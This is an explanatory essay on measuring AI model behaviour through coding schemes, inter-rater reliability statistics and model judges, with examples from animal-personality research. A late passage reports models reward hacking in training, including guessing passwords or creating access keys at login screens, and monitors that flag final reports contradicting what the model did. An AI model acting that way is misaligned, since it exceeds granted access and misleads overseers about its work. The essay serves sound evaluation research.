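Blinding doesn't stop opinions from spreading during the trial. To limit their influence, employees can write their reports privately before reading anyone else's, and say whether they had already heard the complaint they are reporting. The lab could wait to open a channel for general impressions until it has these first reports, a week or two after a new snapshot arrives. Employees will still talk to each other, so some of the first reports won't be independent, but they will at least predate any popular post in the channel.

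If an incident is serious, such as the model deleting other people's jobs, the employee who sees it should tell everyone immediately, even though this will make later reports much weaker evidence.

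## Writing a coding scheme for model behaviour

Even blinded readers can disagree about what they are looking for. One may count every "good luck" as winding down early, while another may count only those that leave a question unanswered. The lab therefore has to define in writing what counts. A code is a defined label that a reader applies to a piece of transcript, and a coding scheme is the full set of codes with their definitions, limits and examples. Coders are the people or models that apply the scheme.

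### Where codes come from

The lab could draw its codes from the staff reports, or set them beforehand from a theory or from its published aims for the model. *Three Approaches to Qualitative Content Analysis* (Hsieh and Shannon, 2005) explains both methods with invented studies of dying patients.

In one study, a researcher has no theory about how patients react to entering a hospice. She reads each interview straight through, then goes back and marks the words that seem to express an emotion. After three or four interviews, she chooses preliminary codes. She codes the remaining interviews, adds a code whenever something doesn't fit, and recodes the early interviews. At the end, she merges some codes and splits others. She might find that new patients worry about who will look after a pet, and call this reaction "tying up loose ends".

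Another researcher starts from the psychiatrist Elisabeth Kübler-Ross's five stages of grief: denial, anger, bargaining, depression and acceptance. He defines each stage, marks every passage that seems to express an emotion, and sorts those passages by stage. He creates new codes for passages that fit none of the stages.

Hsieh and Shannon warn that a researcher who starts from the material may miss important categories because they don't understand its context well enough. A researcher who starts from a theory is more likely to find evidence for it than against it, and may overlook the circumstances behind what people say. If an interviewer asks patients whether they felt angry, they may also agree just because they were asked. Their example studies are invented, so they show how these mistakes could happen but not how often.

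The imaginary lab might get codes such as "sums up the whole conversation", "says goodbye" and "declines to continue" from its 30 complaints. But employees complain only about what they mind, so if the model flatters them and they enjoy it, the lab will have no code for flattery. It could get one from its published aims if they included honesty. But if OpenAI had based a scheme only on its aims for its models, it would hardly have included a code for goblins.

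Aims are often too vague to use as codes. "Respects the user's choices" could cover an early goodbye, a refusal and a lecture about diet. Hsieh and Shannon find the same problem in Kübler-Ross's terms, and suggest having an outside auditor review the definitions before the study begins.

They also describe a third method, which starts from particular words. A researcher counts "die", "death" and "dying" in conversations between doctors and patients, then looks for the euphemisms people used instead and notes who used them. The lab could search for "good luck" within minutes. The search would also return sessions in which someone was writing a card for a colleague, and it would miss "I'll leave you to it".

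The lab would do best to start with the reports, since they prompted the study, and then go through its own aims to find behaviour that nobody complained about.

### The parts of a code

A code's name alone leaves too much to the coder's judgment. In a 1998 article on codebooks for teams, Kathleen MacQueen and colleagues described entries with six parts: a name, a short definition, a full definition, a rule for when to use the code, a rule for when not to, and examples. The lab's entry for its main code might look like this.

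| Part | Entry |
|---|---|
| Name | Winds down the conversation early |
| Short definition | The model moves to close the conversation before the user has finished. |
| Full definition | The reply contains a closing move, and the transcript shows that the user had not finished. A closing move is a summary of the whole conversation, a farewell, good wishes for what comes next, or a suggestion to stop there. The user had not finished if a question was still unanswered, if they had said that more was coming, or if their next message continues the same subject. |
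| When to use it | Both conditions hold, even if the reply also answers the latest question fully and correctly. |
| When not to use it | The user asked for the closing move, or had just written something that could be a goodbye. The model refuses a request (use "refuses"). The model advises rest but goes on helping (use "advises a break"). The reply sums up only itself (use "recaps reply"). |
| Clear case | The user says they have four questions about a lease. The model answers the third, sums up all its answers so far and writes "Good luck with the move!" |
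| Clear non-case | The user writes "That's everything, thanks", and the model wishes them luck. |
| Borderline case: a summary on request | The user asks for a summary of what they have decided so far. The model gives one, and the user continues. Do not use the code, because the user asked for the summary. If the model also wished the user luck, use it. |
| Borderline case: thanks | The user writes "Thanks, that's clear." The model wishes them luck, and the user asks another question about the same subject. Do not use the code, because the thanks could have been a goodbye. Mark the session "possible goodbye". |

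The entry leaves out what the model wanted and how the user felt, so two coders can settle a disagreement by pointing to the text. But it can miss users who gave up and closed the window after an early goodbye. Coders should ignore an employee's note even if it shows that a user had two more questions. Sessions that nobody reported have no such notes, so the lab would otherwise judge reported and unreported sessions by different standards.

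The coder can also make the opposite mistake. A user who was ready to stop may get an idea for another question from a good summary, and the coder will then wrongly record an early ending.

Another lab could reasonably treat the thanks differently. The lab can show how much its own decision matters by marking these sessions. If coders mark 12 of the 300 sampled sessions as possible goodbyes, the opposite rule would raise the rate from 10% to 14%.

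### The unit of coding

Coders also have to know whether they are applying the code to a single reply, an exchange (a user's question and everything that follows until they move on to another) or a whole session. Suppose the lab codes 300 sessions with each of its two models, and each set contains 1,000 exchanges and 3,000 replies. These invented results are all correct counts of the same transcripts.

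| Unit | New model winds down early in | Old model winds down early in |
|---|---|---|
| Reply | 60 of 3,000 (2.0%) | 42 of 3,000 (1.4%) |
| Exchange | 45 of 1,000 (4.5%) | 40 of 1,000 (4.0%) |
| Session | 30 of 300 (10%) | 36 of 300 (12%) |

The new model looks worse by share of replies but better by share of sessions, because it shows the behaviour in fewer sessions but repeats it more often within them. The difference between 30 and 36 sessions could easily be chance, but the two measures would still give opposite results in larger samples with the same shares. The session is the better unit for telling users how likely they are to encounter the behaviour, while the reply may be more useful to engineers trying to train it out of the model.

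The lab also needs a rule for repetition. If the model says goodbye in three consecutive replies, a coder could record three events or one long one. *Testing for personality consistency across naturally occurring behavioral contexts in sanctuary chimpanzees* describes a similar rule for video recordings. The researchers treated an action as separate from a series only if at least five seconds separated it from other actions, because counting every movement could have exaggerated the differences between individuals. The lab could count a closing move as a new event only if the model has answered at least one question without one since the last event.

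The chimpanzee researchers also watched the recordings once to code 22 behaviours and again to code eight contexts. The lab could likewise code the conversations' endings in a first pass and their topic, standing instructions and type of work in a second. Otherwise, a coder who has just noted that a conversation was about someone's divorce may judge its ending more harshly.

Whatever unit they are coding, coders also need to read the messages around it. For example, they can't tell from a reply alone whether the user had finished, so they need the earlier messages and the user's next one.

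### Trying out the scheme and then freezing it

The first version of a code usually has to change once coders apply it to transcripts. Suppose two coders independently apply the lab's first draft to the 30 sessions that employees complained about and 30 ordinary ones. They disagree about nine sessions, and in six of those the user had said thanks. The coders discuss the disagreements, add the rule about possible goodbyes, and try the new version on another batch. When further batches no longer lead to changes, the lab freezes the scheme by saving a dated version that nobody may alter during the main count.

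The coders wait until then to open the random sample of 300 sessions from which the lab will estimate the rate. If they had used that sample to improve the definition, they could have unintentionally adjusted it until the result looked right. They will still find endings that the scheme doesn't cover, which they can put under "other ending" for the next version. If a serious fault forces them to change the code halfway, they should recode everything they have read and test the new version on another fresh sample.

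Reports used to develop a code can't also serve as evidence for it. If the coders define "early winding down" by what the 30 complaints have in common, the code will fit nearly all of them, so a count of 28 out of 30 would show only that the coders had read the complaints carefully.

Patterns within the complaints can mislead in the same way. Suppose the coders check the 30 complaints for 50 features unrelated to early endings, such as a mention of a deadline, and each feature occurs independently in 10% of all sessions. There is about a 73% chance that at least one feature will appear in seven or more of the complaints, over twice its usual share. If that feature is the mention of a deadline, the lab might announce that the model hurries people who have deadlines. If the lab then checked 30 new complaints for that feature alone, the chance of finding it in seven or more would be under 3%.

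The lab can also use new complaints to check whether the code captures what staff mean. If another 20 people complain about early endings and the frozen code fits only eight of their sessions, the definition has probably missed much of what annoys them. The rate from the random sample would still be correct for the defined behaviour, but the lab shouldn't present it as the rate of what staff complained about.

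### Acts and traits

The coding scheme records acts, but employees often describe traits, for example that the model "is abrupt". The lab could use that description directly and ask them to rate each model's abruptness from 1 to 7.

Researchers who study animal personality have long used both rating and coding. *Rating vs. Coding in Animal Personality Research* (2010), a brief report on ten bushbabies, defines rating as scoring an animal's general tendencies from experience of it, and coding as scoring what it does at the time, in a specific context. Raters are often keepers or researchers who know the animals well. *Personality links with lifespan in chimpanzees* describes a questionnaire of 54 traits, each with a short explanation. For example, a fearful chimpanzee overreacts to real or imagined threats by screaming, grimacing or running away.

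Raters agree much more about some traits than others. *Comparison of personality domains derived from personality ratings and behavioral observations* (Katayama, Nakamichi and Yamada, 2026) used ratings of 32 Japanese macaques at a Kyoto monkey park by three researchers who had each known the group for at least two years. On a scale where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means none, the reliability of the averaged ratings was 0.94 for "dominant", 0.73 for "sociable" and 0.43 for "friendly", but about zero for "playful" and "anxious". The mean reliability across 55 items was 0.37.

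Observers who have known their subjects for years may still disagree about them. In *Personality in the chimpanzees of Gombe National Park* (Weiss, 2017), field assistants rated wild chimpanzees they had followed for years. The reliability of a single rater was about 0.4 for "dominant" in both communities, but for "sociable" it was only 0.21 in one and 0.06 in the other, and for "predictable" it was about 0.05. Dominance may be easier to rate because observers can see which animal gives way.

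Averaging several raters' scores improves reliability. In *Personality, cognition and behavior in chimpanzees*, a study of 14 chimpanzees, mean reliability was 0.38 for one rater and 0.77 for the average of all the raters. Averaging evens out the raters' individual quirks but not an opinion they share. To keep raters from forming a shared opinion, Katayama and colleagues told theirs not to discuss the animals' scores.

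### Whether ratings match what animals do

Katayama followed each macaque for an average of 6.6 hours and coded 20 behaviours. These formed two stable patterns, one mainly of spending time with relatives and the other of grooming non-relatives. Neither pattern predicted the ratings of dominance, anxiety or friendliness once the researchers had allowed for sex, age, rank and number of relatives. Higher-ranking macaques got higher ratings for friendliness, so the raters may partly have been responding to status. With only 32 animals, the study could have missed a modest link between ratings and behaviour.

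The researchers dropped 11 of the 20 coded behaviours because individual differences were not stable enough between two periods of observation. The rate of aggression had zero stability, although the raters agreed fairly well (0.65) on which animals were "aggressive". A few hours of observation may include too few fights to tell the animals apart, whereas someone who has known them for years has seen many more. The raters could also have been repeating the animals' reputations, and the study can't separate these explanations.

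In *Long-term stability of chimpanzee personality*, Murray and Diaz (2025) compared assessments of the same zoo group 25 years apart. For the 11 chimpanzees present both times, the early ratings mostly did not correlate with the later codings. The early and late codings did correlate with each other, so time alone doesn't explain the mismatch, though 11 animals is a very small sample. Despite the mismatch, Murray and Diaz argue that ratings give a fuller picture, because they include qualities such as gentleness and apprehension that the codings missed.

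Other researchers are more confident that ratings reflect behaviour. *Personality traits, rank attainment, and siring success*, another study of the Gombe chimpanzees, cites several studies in which ratings predicted behaviour measured later. The lifespan study cites evidence that ratings are more reliable than codings. Ratings are also fairly stable over time. Freeman and Gosling's 2010 review of primate research found a mean correlation of 0.58 between earlier and later ratings in eight studies. However, raters can agree about an animal for years while describing something other than the behaviour a coder counts.

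The wording of a rating question makes a difference. Uher and Asendorpf (2008) found in 20 great apes that ratings of described behaviour predicted the apes' actions better than ratings of adjectives did. Munch and colleagues (2018) found that agreement between novices and a working-dog expert depended strongly on the instrument used to assess the dogs. If the lab wants a rating that corresponds to its code, it should ask "How often did the model try to close the conversation before you had finished?" rather than "How abrupt is the model?"

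### What carries over to models

The lab can't copy the animal studies directly, because it has too few models. With 32 macaques, researchers can test whether the animals that people rate as friendlier also groom more. With two models, the ranking by ratings would match the ranking by behaviour counts half the time by chance. The lab could add older models and earlier snapshots, although snapshots from a single training run may be too alike to count as separate individuals.

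Employees also see different behaviour from the same model. Several people can watch the same macaque, but each employee judges a model mainly from their own conversations, which they helped to shape. If an engineer rates the model 6 for abruptness and a writer rates it 2, both may be right about their own sessions. The lab could also ask them to rate the same ten transcripts. If they agree on those, the difference probably came from their sessions rather than from how they use the scale.

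Coders have far more behaviour to study in models than in animals. Katayama watched 32 animals for more than 200 hours, and even that was too little for rare behaviour. The lab already has 20,000 recorded sessions, so its coders can check whether the model winds down early with different users and on different subjects, and whether it does related things, such as giving one-line answers to follow-up questions. If it winds down early but does none of the related things, "abrupt" is too broad a description.

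Ratings can still help the lab find acts it has no code for. Suppose employees rate the new model 5.5 for abruptness on average and the old model 3.5, but coders find early endings in 10% of sessions with each. The employees may be reacting to something the codes miss. The lab can read the sessions of those who gave the highest ratings, draft codes for whatever else might have seemed abrupt, and count those acts in a fresh sample from both models. If it still finds no difference, and most of the raters had read the post about the model always having the last word, the post is a more likely explanation for the ratings than the model's behaviour.

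## Measuring whether coders agree

Once the lab has frozen its coding scheme, two coders read the random sample of 300 sessions separately, without discussing them. For each session, they record whether the model wound down the conversation early. The table shows invented results for this example.

| | Second coder says yes | Second coder says no | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| First coder says yes | 24 | 6 | 30 |
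| First coder says no | 10 | 260 | 270 |
| Total | 34 | 266 | 300 |

The coders gave the same answer for 284 of the 300 sessions, or about 95%. Most of that agreement comes from ordinary sessions that left little to disagree about. If the second coder had answered "no" every time without opening a transcript, the two would still have agreed on 270 sessions, or 90%.

Guesswork can produce high agreement too. Hallgren (2012), in *Computing Inter-Rater Reliability for Observational Data*, calculates that two coders who each label a random 10% of people as depressed will agree on about 82% of them. They both label the person as depressed in 1% of cases, and neither does in 81%.

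### Correcting for chance

In 1960 the psychologist Jacob Cohen proposed a measure, kappa, that allows for this. It starts from the agreement we would expect if each coder gave the same number of yeses as before but scattered them over the sessions at random. Call this chance agreement *P*ₑ, and the observed agreement *P*ₒ. Perfect coders would beat chance by 1 − *P*ₑ, whereas the real coders beat it by *P*ₒ − *P*ₑ. Kappa is the real coders' margin as a share of the perfect coders' margin:

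κ = (*P*ₒ − *P*ₑ) / (1 − *P*ₑ)

For early winding down, the calculation goes like this:

1. The first coder says yes in 10% of sessions and the second in 11.3%. By chance, they would both say yes in 0.100 × 0.113, or 1.1%, of sessions.
2. They would both say no in 0.900 × 0.887, or 79.8%.
3. Chance agreement is therefore 80.9%.
4. Observed agreement is 94.7%, so kappa is (0.947 − 0.809) / (1 − 0.809), or 0.72.

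A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. The coder who answered "no" without reading would have had a kappa of 0. With only 300 sessions, the 95% interval around 0.72 runs from about 0.59 to 0.85.

Without this correction, published figures can be hard to interpret. For OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), clinicians judged whether the model's replies to people in distress were desirable, and they agreed 71% to 77% of the time. If they found half of the replies undesirable, kappa would be 0.42 to 0.54. If they found only a fifth undesirable, it would be 0.09 to 0.28. OpenAI acknowledges that its experts sometimes disagreed and calls their reliability "fair", but it doesn't give the figures needed to calculate kappa.

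Kappa doesn't show which way the coders disagree. In the lab's table, the first coder alone said yes in 6 of the 16 disputed sessions and the second coder alone in 10, so neither was much more likely than the other to report an early ending. If the second coder alone had said yes in all 16, kappa would still be 0.72, but the first coder would have found the behaviour in 8% of sessions and the second in 13%. The lab should therefore publish the whole table along with kappa.

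The coders then discuss the 16 disputed sessions and decide that six were early endings. With the 24 they had already agreed on, this makes 30 sessions coded yes, so the lab reports a rate of 10%. The total could have been anything from 24 to 40, depending on how the coders settled the disputes.

The lab has to calculate kappa from the answers the coders gave before they discussed their disagreements, because afterwards they agree on every session, however vague the scheme is. Virginia Tech's *Path A — Inter-Rater Reliability* explains that the same is true of batches that coders talk through while they are still writing a scheme. The lab therefore needs fresh sessions to measure agreement, which the random sample provides.

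### When the behaviour is rare

Suppose the coders also look for condescension, meaning that the model talks down to the user. They find much less of it.

| | Second coder says yes | Second coder says no | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| First coder says yes | 2 | 8 | 10 |
| First coder says no | 6 | 284 | 290 |
| Total | 8 | 292 | 300 |

The coders agree on 286 sessions, again about 95%. But chance agreement is now 94.2%, so kappa is only 0.20. A coder who answered "no" every time, without reading the sessions, would have agreed with the first coder on 290 of them, four more than the second coder did.

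Real studies also find high agreement and low kappa together. *Translation, contextual adaptation, and preliminary evaluation of INCRESE-Norwegian Young* tested a checklist for describing people's stories of recovery, and had coders apply it twice. They gave the same answer 98.2% of the time on whether the narrator had a physical illness, but the average kappa was 0.22. Kappa was higher, at 0.66, for the narrator's stage of recovery, although they gave the same answer less often, 86.3% of the time. Kappa can even fall below zero when coders agree on nearly everything, as *Observer agreement paradoxes in 2x2 tables* shows.

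Some researchers blame kappa for this. In *Interrater reliability estimators tested against true interrater reliabilities*, Zhao, Feng and colleagues (2022) had more than 300 people compare the lengths of bars on a screen. They had set the lengths themselves, so they could work out how often two people agreed through lucky guesses. They grouped the answers into 384 sets of 100 pairs, subtracted the agreement due to lucky guesses, and treated the remaining agreement as the true reliability.

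Raw agreement overestimated true reliability by 13 percentage points on average, but it explained 84% of the variation in reliability between sets. Kappa underestimated reliability by about 32 points and explained 31% of the variation. It averaged 0.37 when the right answers were evenly split between categories and 0.04 when 99 in 100 belonged to one category, although true reliability hardly changed. Zhao and colleagues argue that kappa is calculated as if coders guessed as much as possible, whereas honest coders guess only when they can't tell.

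This is a good reason not to take a low kappa as proof of careless coding, but it doesn't justify relying on the lab's 95% figure for condescension. When 99 of 100 answers are the same, true reliability depends almost entirely on how well people judge the common kind, and the lab wants to know whether its coders can recognise the rare kind. Between them, the coders called 16 sessions condescending, and they agreed on two.

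Other coefficients don't always show this. Gwet's AC1, which came closest to true reliability in the experiment with the bars, assumes little chance agreement when one answer dominates. It is slightly higher for condescension (0.95) than for early winding down (0.93), even though the coders could hardly agree about condescension.

For rare behaviour, the lab should also report agreement on the positive cases. This is twice the number of sessions that both coders marked, divided by the total number of yeses from both coders. It is 48/64, or 75%, for early winding down and 4/18, or 22%, for condescension. Agreement on the negative cases, calculated the same way, is 97% and 98%. These figures show that the coders can recognise ordinary sessions but don't share an idea of condescension. The rates alone would not have shown this, because the coders found condescension in similar shares of sessions,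 3.3% and 2.7%.

Kappa is also unstable with so few cases. If the coders had agreed that two of the disputed sessions were condescending, kappa would have risen from 0.20 to 0.38. To get a more stable figure, the lab could assemble a separate set of, say, 60 sessions that employees had complained about and 60 ordinary ones, without telling the coders which were which. This would test the definition on many more sessions that are likely to be condescending, but the resulting kappa would apply only to that mixture.

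The rarer the behaviour, the more a small difference between coders affects its estimated rate. OpenAI estimates that 0.07% of ChatGPT's weekly users show possible signs of psychosis or mania, or 70 in every 100,000. A coder who found all 70 but also wrongly marked 0.07% of the other users would report about 140.

### Several coders and ratings on a scale

Cohen's kappa requires two coders who have both read every session. If the lab prefers to share the work among five people, each reading 120 sessions so that every session has two readers, it can use Krippendorff's alpha instead. According to Krippendorff (2021), in *Computing Krippendorff's Alpha Reliability*, alpha works with any number of coders, missing data, small samples, and ranks or numerical scores as well as categories.

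Alpha compares disagreement rather than agreement:

α = 1 − (observed disagreement / disagreement expected by chance)

To calculate alpha for early winding down, the lab pools all 600 judgements by the original two coders, 64 yeses and 536 noes. Two judgements drawn at random would differ 19.1% of the time. The two coders' judgements of the same session differ 5.3% of the time, so alpha is 1 − 0.053/0.191, or 0.72. With five coders, the calculation uses whatever pairs of judgements exist for each session. For condescension, alpha is 0.20, the same as kappa, so switching to alpha doesn't help with rare behaviour.

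If employees rate transcripts for abruptness from 1 to 7, the usual measure is the intraclass correlation. It treats each rating as a true score plus an error, and gives the share of the variation in ratings that comes from the true scores:

true variance / (true variance + error variance)

If the true scores have a variance of 4 and the errors a variance of 1, the intraclass correlation is 0.80. If the lab picks transcripts that are all about equally abrupt, so that the true variance is only 0.5, the correlation falls to 0.33, even though the raters are just as careful. Hallgren describes the same effect in ratings of therapists' empathy, which become less reliable when all the therapists are so well trained that they score 4 or 5 out of 5.

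The intraclass correlation has several versions. Suppose one rater gives three transcripts 2, 3 and 4, and another gives them 4, 5 and 6. The consistency version is a perfect 1, because the raters see the same differences between transcripts. The absolute-agreement version is 0.33, because the second rater always scores two points higher. Consistency is enough for comparing two models if everyone rates both, since a harsh rater is harsh on both. If the lab wants to publish an average of 5.5 as meaningful in itself, it needs absolute agreement.

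The lab can predict how much reliability it will gain by averaging several people's ratings. The average of *k* raters has the same true variance as one rater's scores but only 1/*k* of the error variance, as long as the raters' errors are independent. If a single rater's reliability is *r*, the reliability of the average is therefore

*kr* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*r*)

The Spearman-Brown formula, which Charles Spearman and William Brown published separately in 1910, estimates how reliable the average of several ratings is. If one employee's ratings of abruptness have a reliability of 0.30, the average of five employees' ratings has a reliability of 0.68, and the average of ten has 0.81. The lab can claim 0.81 only if it averages ten ratings of each transcript. If ten people rate a trial batch and one person rates everything else, the ratings outside the trial batch still have a reliability of 0.30.

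The formula overstates reliability if raters share their errors. Suppose they all know which transcripts came from the new model and have heard that it is abrupt. They will all rate those transcripts too high for abruptness, and the intraclass correlation will count this as a true difference between transcripts. Adding more raters who have heard the same claim will make the ratings look even more reliable.

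### How much agreement is enough

The most widely used labels for kappa come from a 1977 article by Richard Landis and Gary Koch, who called values up to 0.20 "slight", up to 0.40 "fair", up to 0.60 "moderate", up to 0.80 "substantial" and anything higher "almost perfect". Krippendorff was stricter, advising researchers to discount results below 0.67 and to draw only tentative conclusions from those between 0.67 and 0.80. The lab's 0.72 for early winding down is therefore "substantial" on Landis and Koch's scale but supports only tentative conclusions by Krippendorff's standard, and the interval around it extends from below 0.67 to above 0.80.

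These limits are conventions, and no calculation shows that coding becomes trustworthy at 0.67 or 0.80. Hallgren notes that Krippendorff based his limits on his own work in content analysis and recognised that other studies might need different ones. *Assessing agreement using Cohen's kappa*, a statistics page from the University of York, says that what counts as good agreement depends on what the assessment is for. A kappa of 0.72 may be high enough for deciding whether early endings deserve an engineer's time, but too low for deciding whether to discipline an employee.

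The label also depends on which coefficient a researcher picks. In *On the Usefulness of Interrater Reliability Coefficients*, Ten Hove, Jorgensen and Van der Ark (2018) applied up to 20 coefficients to each of four sets of ratings. For one set, in which four raters judged how credible 20 testimonies were, the results ranged from 0.04 (slight) to 0.92 (almost perfect). Some of these coefficients were meant for unordered categories and didn't suit the data, but even those meant for numerical ratings ranged from 0.10 to 0.92. A lab that tried several coefficients and published the highest result could make an unreliable scheme look reliable, so it should choose its coefficient before coding starts and name it in the report.

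A lab could also set its own limit by working out how much harm a given amount of disagreement would do. In *Reliability in evaluator-based tests*, Beckler, Thumser and colleagues (2018) simulated 4,900 evaluators by adding different mixtures of systematic and random error to 300 time measurements that three experts had made from video. They could then see how much error corresponded to a particular level of agreement. Even a rough version of this would be useful for early endings. The rate would have been 8% or 13%, depending on which way the coders had settled all 16 disputes. If the lab would respond to the behaviour in the same way at either rate, the coders agree well enough for that decision.

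### Whether to seek agreement at all

Some qualitative researchers think measuring agreement is a mistake in their kind of work. In *One size fits all?*, the psychologists Braun and Clarke recall a reviewer who told them to explain how they had tried to avoid bias. They thought the request made no sense for their method, reflexive thematic analysis, in which a researcher reads material repeatedly and develops themes from it. Braun and Clarke regard the researcher's own experience as a resource, and think the researcher makes themes rather than finds them. They call attempts to demonstrate reliable coding in such work "illogical, incoherent and ultimately meaningless".

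One of their examples is a study of foreign domestic workers in Hong Kong. Its author drew on memories of employing such workers and of being a junior nurse to think about what participants had left unsaid. A second coder without those memories might have read the same words differently, and neither reading would have been wrong. Making the two coders agree would have meant leaving out the more perceptive parts of the author's reading.

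Braun and Clarke distinguish their reflexive method from other kinds of thematic analysis that use a fixed set of codes and several independent coders, for which agreement is a normal test of quality. They object to journals and reviewers demanding agreement scores for every kind, and to the many researchers who cite the reflexive method and then report a kappa.

O'Connor and Joffe (2020), in *Intercoder Reliability in Qualitative Research*, argue that checking agreement can make coding more systematic and easier for outsiders to follow, prompt a team to discuss where its members differ, and persuade readers who would otherwise distrust qualitative findings. They accept that it doesn't suit every study. Coulston, Lynch and Vears (2025), in *Collaborative coding in inductive content analysis*, take a middle position, in which several people code the same material mainly because each brings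 a different perspective.

What the lab wants to claim determines how far each argument applies to the remark about early endings. To show that the model wound down early at least once, the lab needs one clear transcript and no agreement coefficient. A second reader is still useful, because if two careful people can't agree that the transcript shows the behaviour, the lab should find a better example.

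O'Connor and Joffe are right that a lab reporting a rate should check whether its coders agree. If one coder finds early endings in 10% of sessions and another in 4%, the published rate depends on who did the reading, and readers need to know that. Braun and Clarke's argument against such checks doesn't excuse the lab, because they also object to counting themes in reflexive work.

A comparison between two models needs coders to agree for the same reason, although moderate disagreement is less damaging than it might seem. As with the lab's monitor, errors that are equally common with both models make a real difference look smaller but don't create a false one. Coders who know which model is which can create a false difference, because they may make different errors with each.

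Braun and Clarke's argument applies best to traits. Someone has to decide whether early goodbyes, one-line answers and unprompted summaries add up to impatience or something else, such as a wish to be tidy. A thoughtful employee who has used the model for weeks may see a connection that nobody else does, and a vote among coders wouldn't improve it. But to find out whether these acts recur with different users and on different subjects, the lab has to count them, and for that it needs coders who agree.

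Agreement between coders is least useful for supporting claims about cause. It helps when a lab removes an instruction to be brief and counts early endings again, because the comparison needs reliable counts. But if three coders read the transcripts and all conclude that training taught the model to be brief, their agreement is no evidence about the training.

A portrait such as Anthropic's Impressions section is closer to reflexive analysis than to a count, so reporting a kappa would add little. A developer that chooses this kind of analysis should avoid words that imply a count, such as "frequent", and should say who wrote the portrait and what they had been using the model for. Braun and Clarke object to the phrase "themes emerged" because it obscures who chose the themes, and a system card can obscure who wrote it in the same way.

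### How coders can agree and still be wrong

Two coders who wrote a scheme together may agree because they remember conversations that the written version leaves out. *Inter-Coder Agreement in Qualitative Coding* warns that statistics can create an illusion of rigour if they show only that one team agrees with itself. The lab can test this by giving the written scheme to someone from another team, who codes 100 of the sessions without help from the original pair. If the newcomer's kappa with each original coder is much lower than 0.72, the definition needs more work.

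Coders who agree could all be making the same mistake, since a reliable measurement need not be valid. If a scheme for identifying abrupt endings told coders to mark every "good luck", they would agree almost perfectly but count many endings that came at the right moment. Coders who have all heard that the model is abrupt may also misread the same harmless endings as abrupt.

Settling disputes doesn't reveal these errors, because the coders never look again at the 260 sessions they both coded no. The lab could ask someone else to reread 50 of those, chosen at random. If two turned out to be early endings, that would suggest about ten among all 260, and the estimated rate would rise from 10% to 13%. A check this small would leave the correction very uncertain, but it would show that both coders were missing cases.

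A user may have been ready to stop until the model's summary prompted another question. The definition counts that user as unfinished, so rereading the conversation won't reveal this. The lab has to ask the employees who had the conversations. If 12 of the 30 sessions coded yes were of this kind, kappa would still be 0.72, even though the model would have ended those 12 conversations at the right time.

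## Models as coders and as judges of character traits

The lab's two readers would need nearly 70 times as long to code all 20,000 sessions as to code 300. A model can apply the same written scheme to all 20,000 within days. It can code particular acts, such as a premature goodbye, or rate a general trait, such as warmth. Developers use the term "judge model" for a model that scores another model's behaviour.

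### Coding acts

The lab's monitor for early winding down is a model coder, so the lab can check it in the same way as a human coder. It caught 24 of the 30 early endings but also raised 27 false alarms, which were more than half of its flags. It was right in 89% of the 300 sessions. Its kappa with the human coders' agreed answers is 0.53, compared with 0.72 between the two human coders.

Running the monitor a second time would not expose these errors. Suppose it gives the same answer in 297 of the 300 sessions. Few pairs of people would agree that often, but the monitor would still repeat most of its mistakes.

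Letting several copies of a monitor vote helps only if they make different mistakes. If five coders each catch 80% of early endings, wrongly flag 10% of ordinary sessions, and make their mistakes independently, a majority vote among them would catch 94% and wrongly flag about 1%. Five copies that all misread the same polite sign-offs would still catch about 80% and wrongly flag about 10%.

Reading the 27 false alarms would be more useful. If the user said thanks in 18 of them, the monitor is probably not applying the rule about possible goodbyes, and a better example in the coding scheme may fix the problem. The lab would then have to test the new version on fresh sessions, as it would with human coders.

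For the Fable 5.1 card, Anthropic used Claude Opus 4.8 as a coder in much this way, to measure how often the new model reasoned during training about whatever would be grading its work. Opus 4.8 received a description of this behaviour and the full transcript, and answered yes or no. It had to ignore cases in which the prompt had already mentioned a grader. Anthropic checked that leaving those cases out of the denominator did not change which kinds of task had the highest rates. It also printed an example drawn at random from the transcripts coded yes, which gives readers a fairer idea of what the code covers than a hand-picked example would.

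Anthropic designed another of its model coders to flag a final report only when it clearly contradicted what the model had done. On a shared set of training tasks, the coder flagged 0.18% of episodes for Mythos 5.1 and 0.59% for the older Opus 4.6. A coder this strict will miss some cases, so the true rates are probably higher, but the comparison is sound if it misses a similar share for both models.

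Model coders have more trouble when it is unclear what should count. In training tasks where the model operates a computer through its screen, Anthropic's classifiers often could not determine whether an action was a reward hack, a way of earning credit that the task's designers had not intended. People reading transcripts noticed that some of these tasks rewarded destructive behaviour. In a few, the model faced a login screen without the password, and training encouraged it to guess one or even create new access keys. Deciding whether a conversation ended too early is closer to identifying a reward hack in these tasks than to spotting a mention of a grader, so the lab should expect its monitor to need a lot of human checking.

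### How Anthropic's audit scores character

Anthropic's character scores are ratings from its automated behavioural audit. For the Fable 5.1 card, Anthropic audited Mythos 5.1, the configuration with fewer safeguards, in about 4,100 simulated investigations. These used about 2,100 scenario descriptions, mostly handwritten. Two investigator models, Mythos 5 and a version of it without safeguards, each worked through the conversation scenarios once.

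An investigator plays the user and can also write the system prompt, make up tool results, or rewind and try something else. One investigation can therefore contain dozens of separate conversations. Mythos 5, acting as the judge, then reads the investigation and scores it out of 10 on several dozen measures.

Ten of the measures concern character:

- warmth
- fun or funny behaviour
- intellectual depth
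- creative mastery
- admirable behaviour
- being good for the user
- supporting the user's autonomy
- condescension
- being a "wet blanket"
- character drift

Anthropic defines warmth as "defaulting to a positive attitude toward the user", including in disagreements where that is appropriate. Character drift means "losing desirable character traits during very long interactions".

Mythos 5.1 often did better than Mythos 5, though Opus 5 beat it on several measures, including admirable behaviour and support for the user's autonomy. Mythos 5.1 did worse than Mythos 5 on warmth and fun, and was more inclined to discourage, dismiss or moralise.

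The judge scores nearly every transcript on every measure, leaving a measure unscored only when it could not possibly apply. For example, it checks a conversation about personal finance for harmful sexual content. An average score therefore depends heavily on the mix of scenarios, and Anthropic considers the scores "valuable primarily for comparing models". A warmth score of 6 would not mean that the model is warm 60% of the time, or that users would find it moderately warm.

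Averaging over so many subjects can also hide a difference that users would notice. Suppose a tenth of an audit's investigations are personal conversations, and a new model scores one point lower than the old model for warmth in those but the same in everything else. Its average falls by only 0.1, which looks trivial on a chart, but anyone who talks to it about a divorce may find it distinctly colder. Separate averages for each type of scenario would show the drop.

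None of the ten measures covers winding down a conversation too early. The closest is probably support for the user's autonomy, since the user should be able to decide when to stop. But a model that says goodbye too soon could even score higher for warmth, because a line like "Good luck with the move!" is friendly.

### The audit by the standards for human coders

The table compares what Anthropic reports about these scores with what a reader would want to know about human coders.

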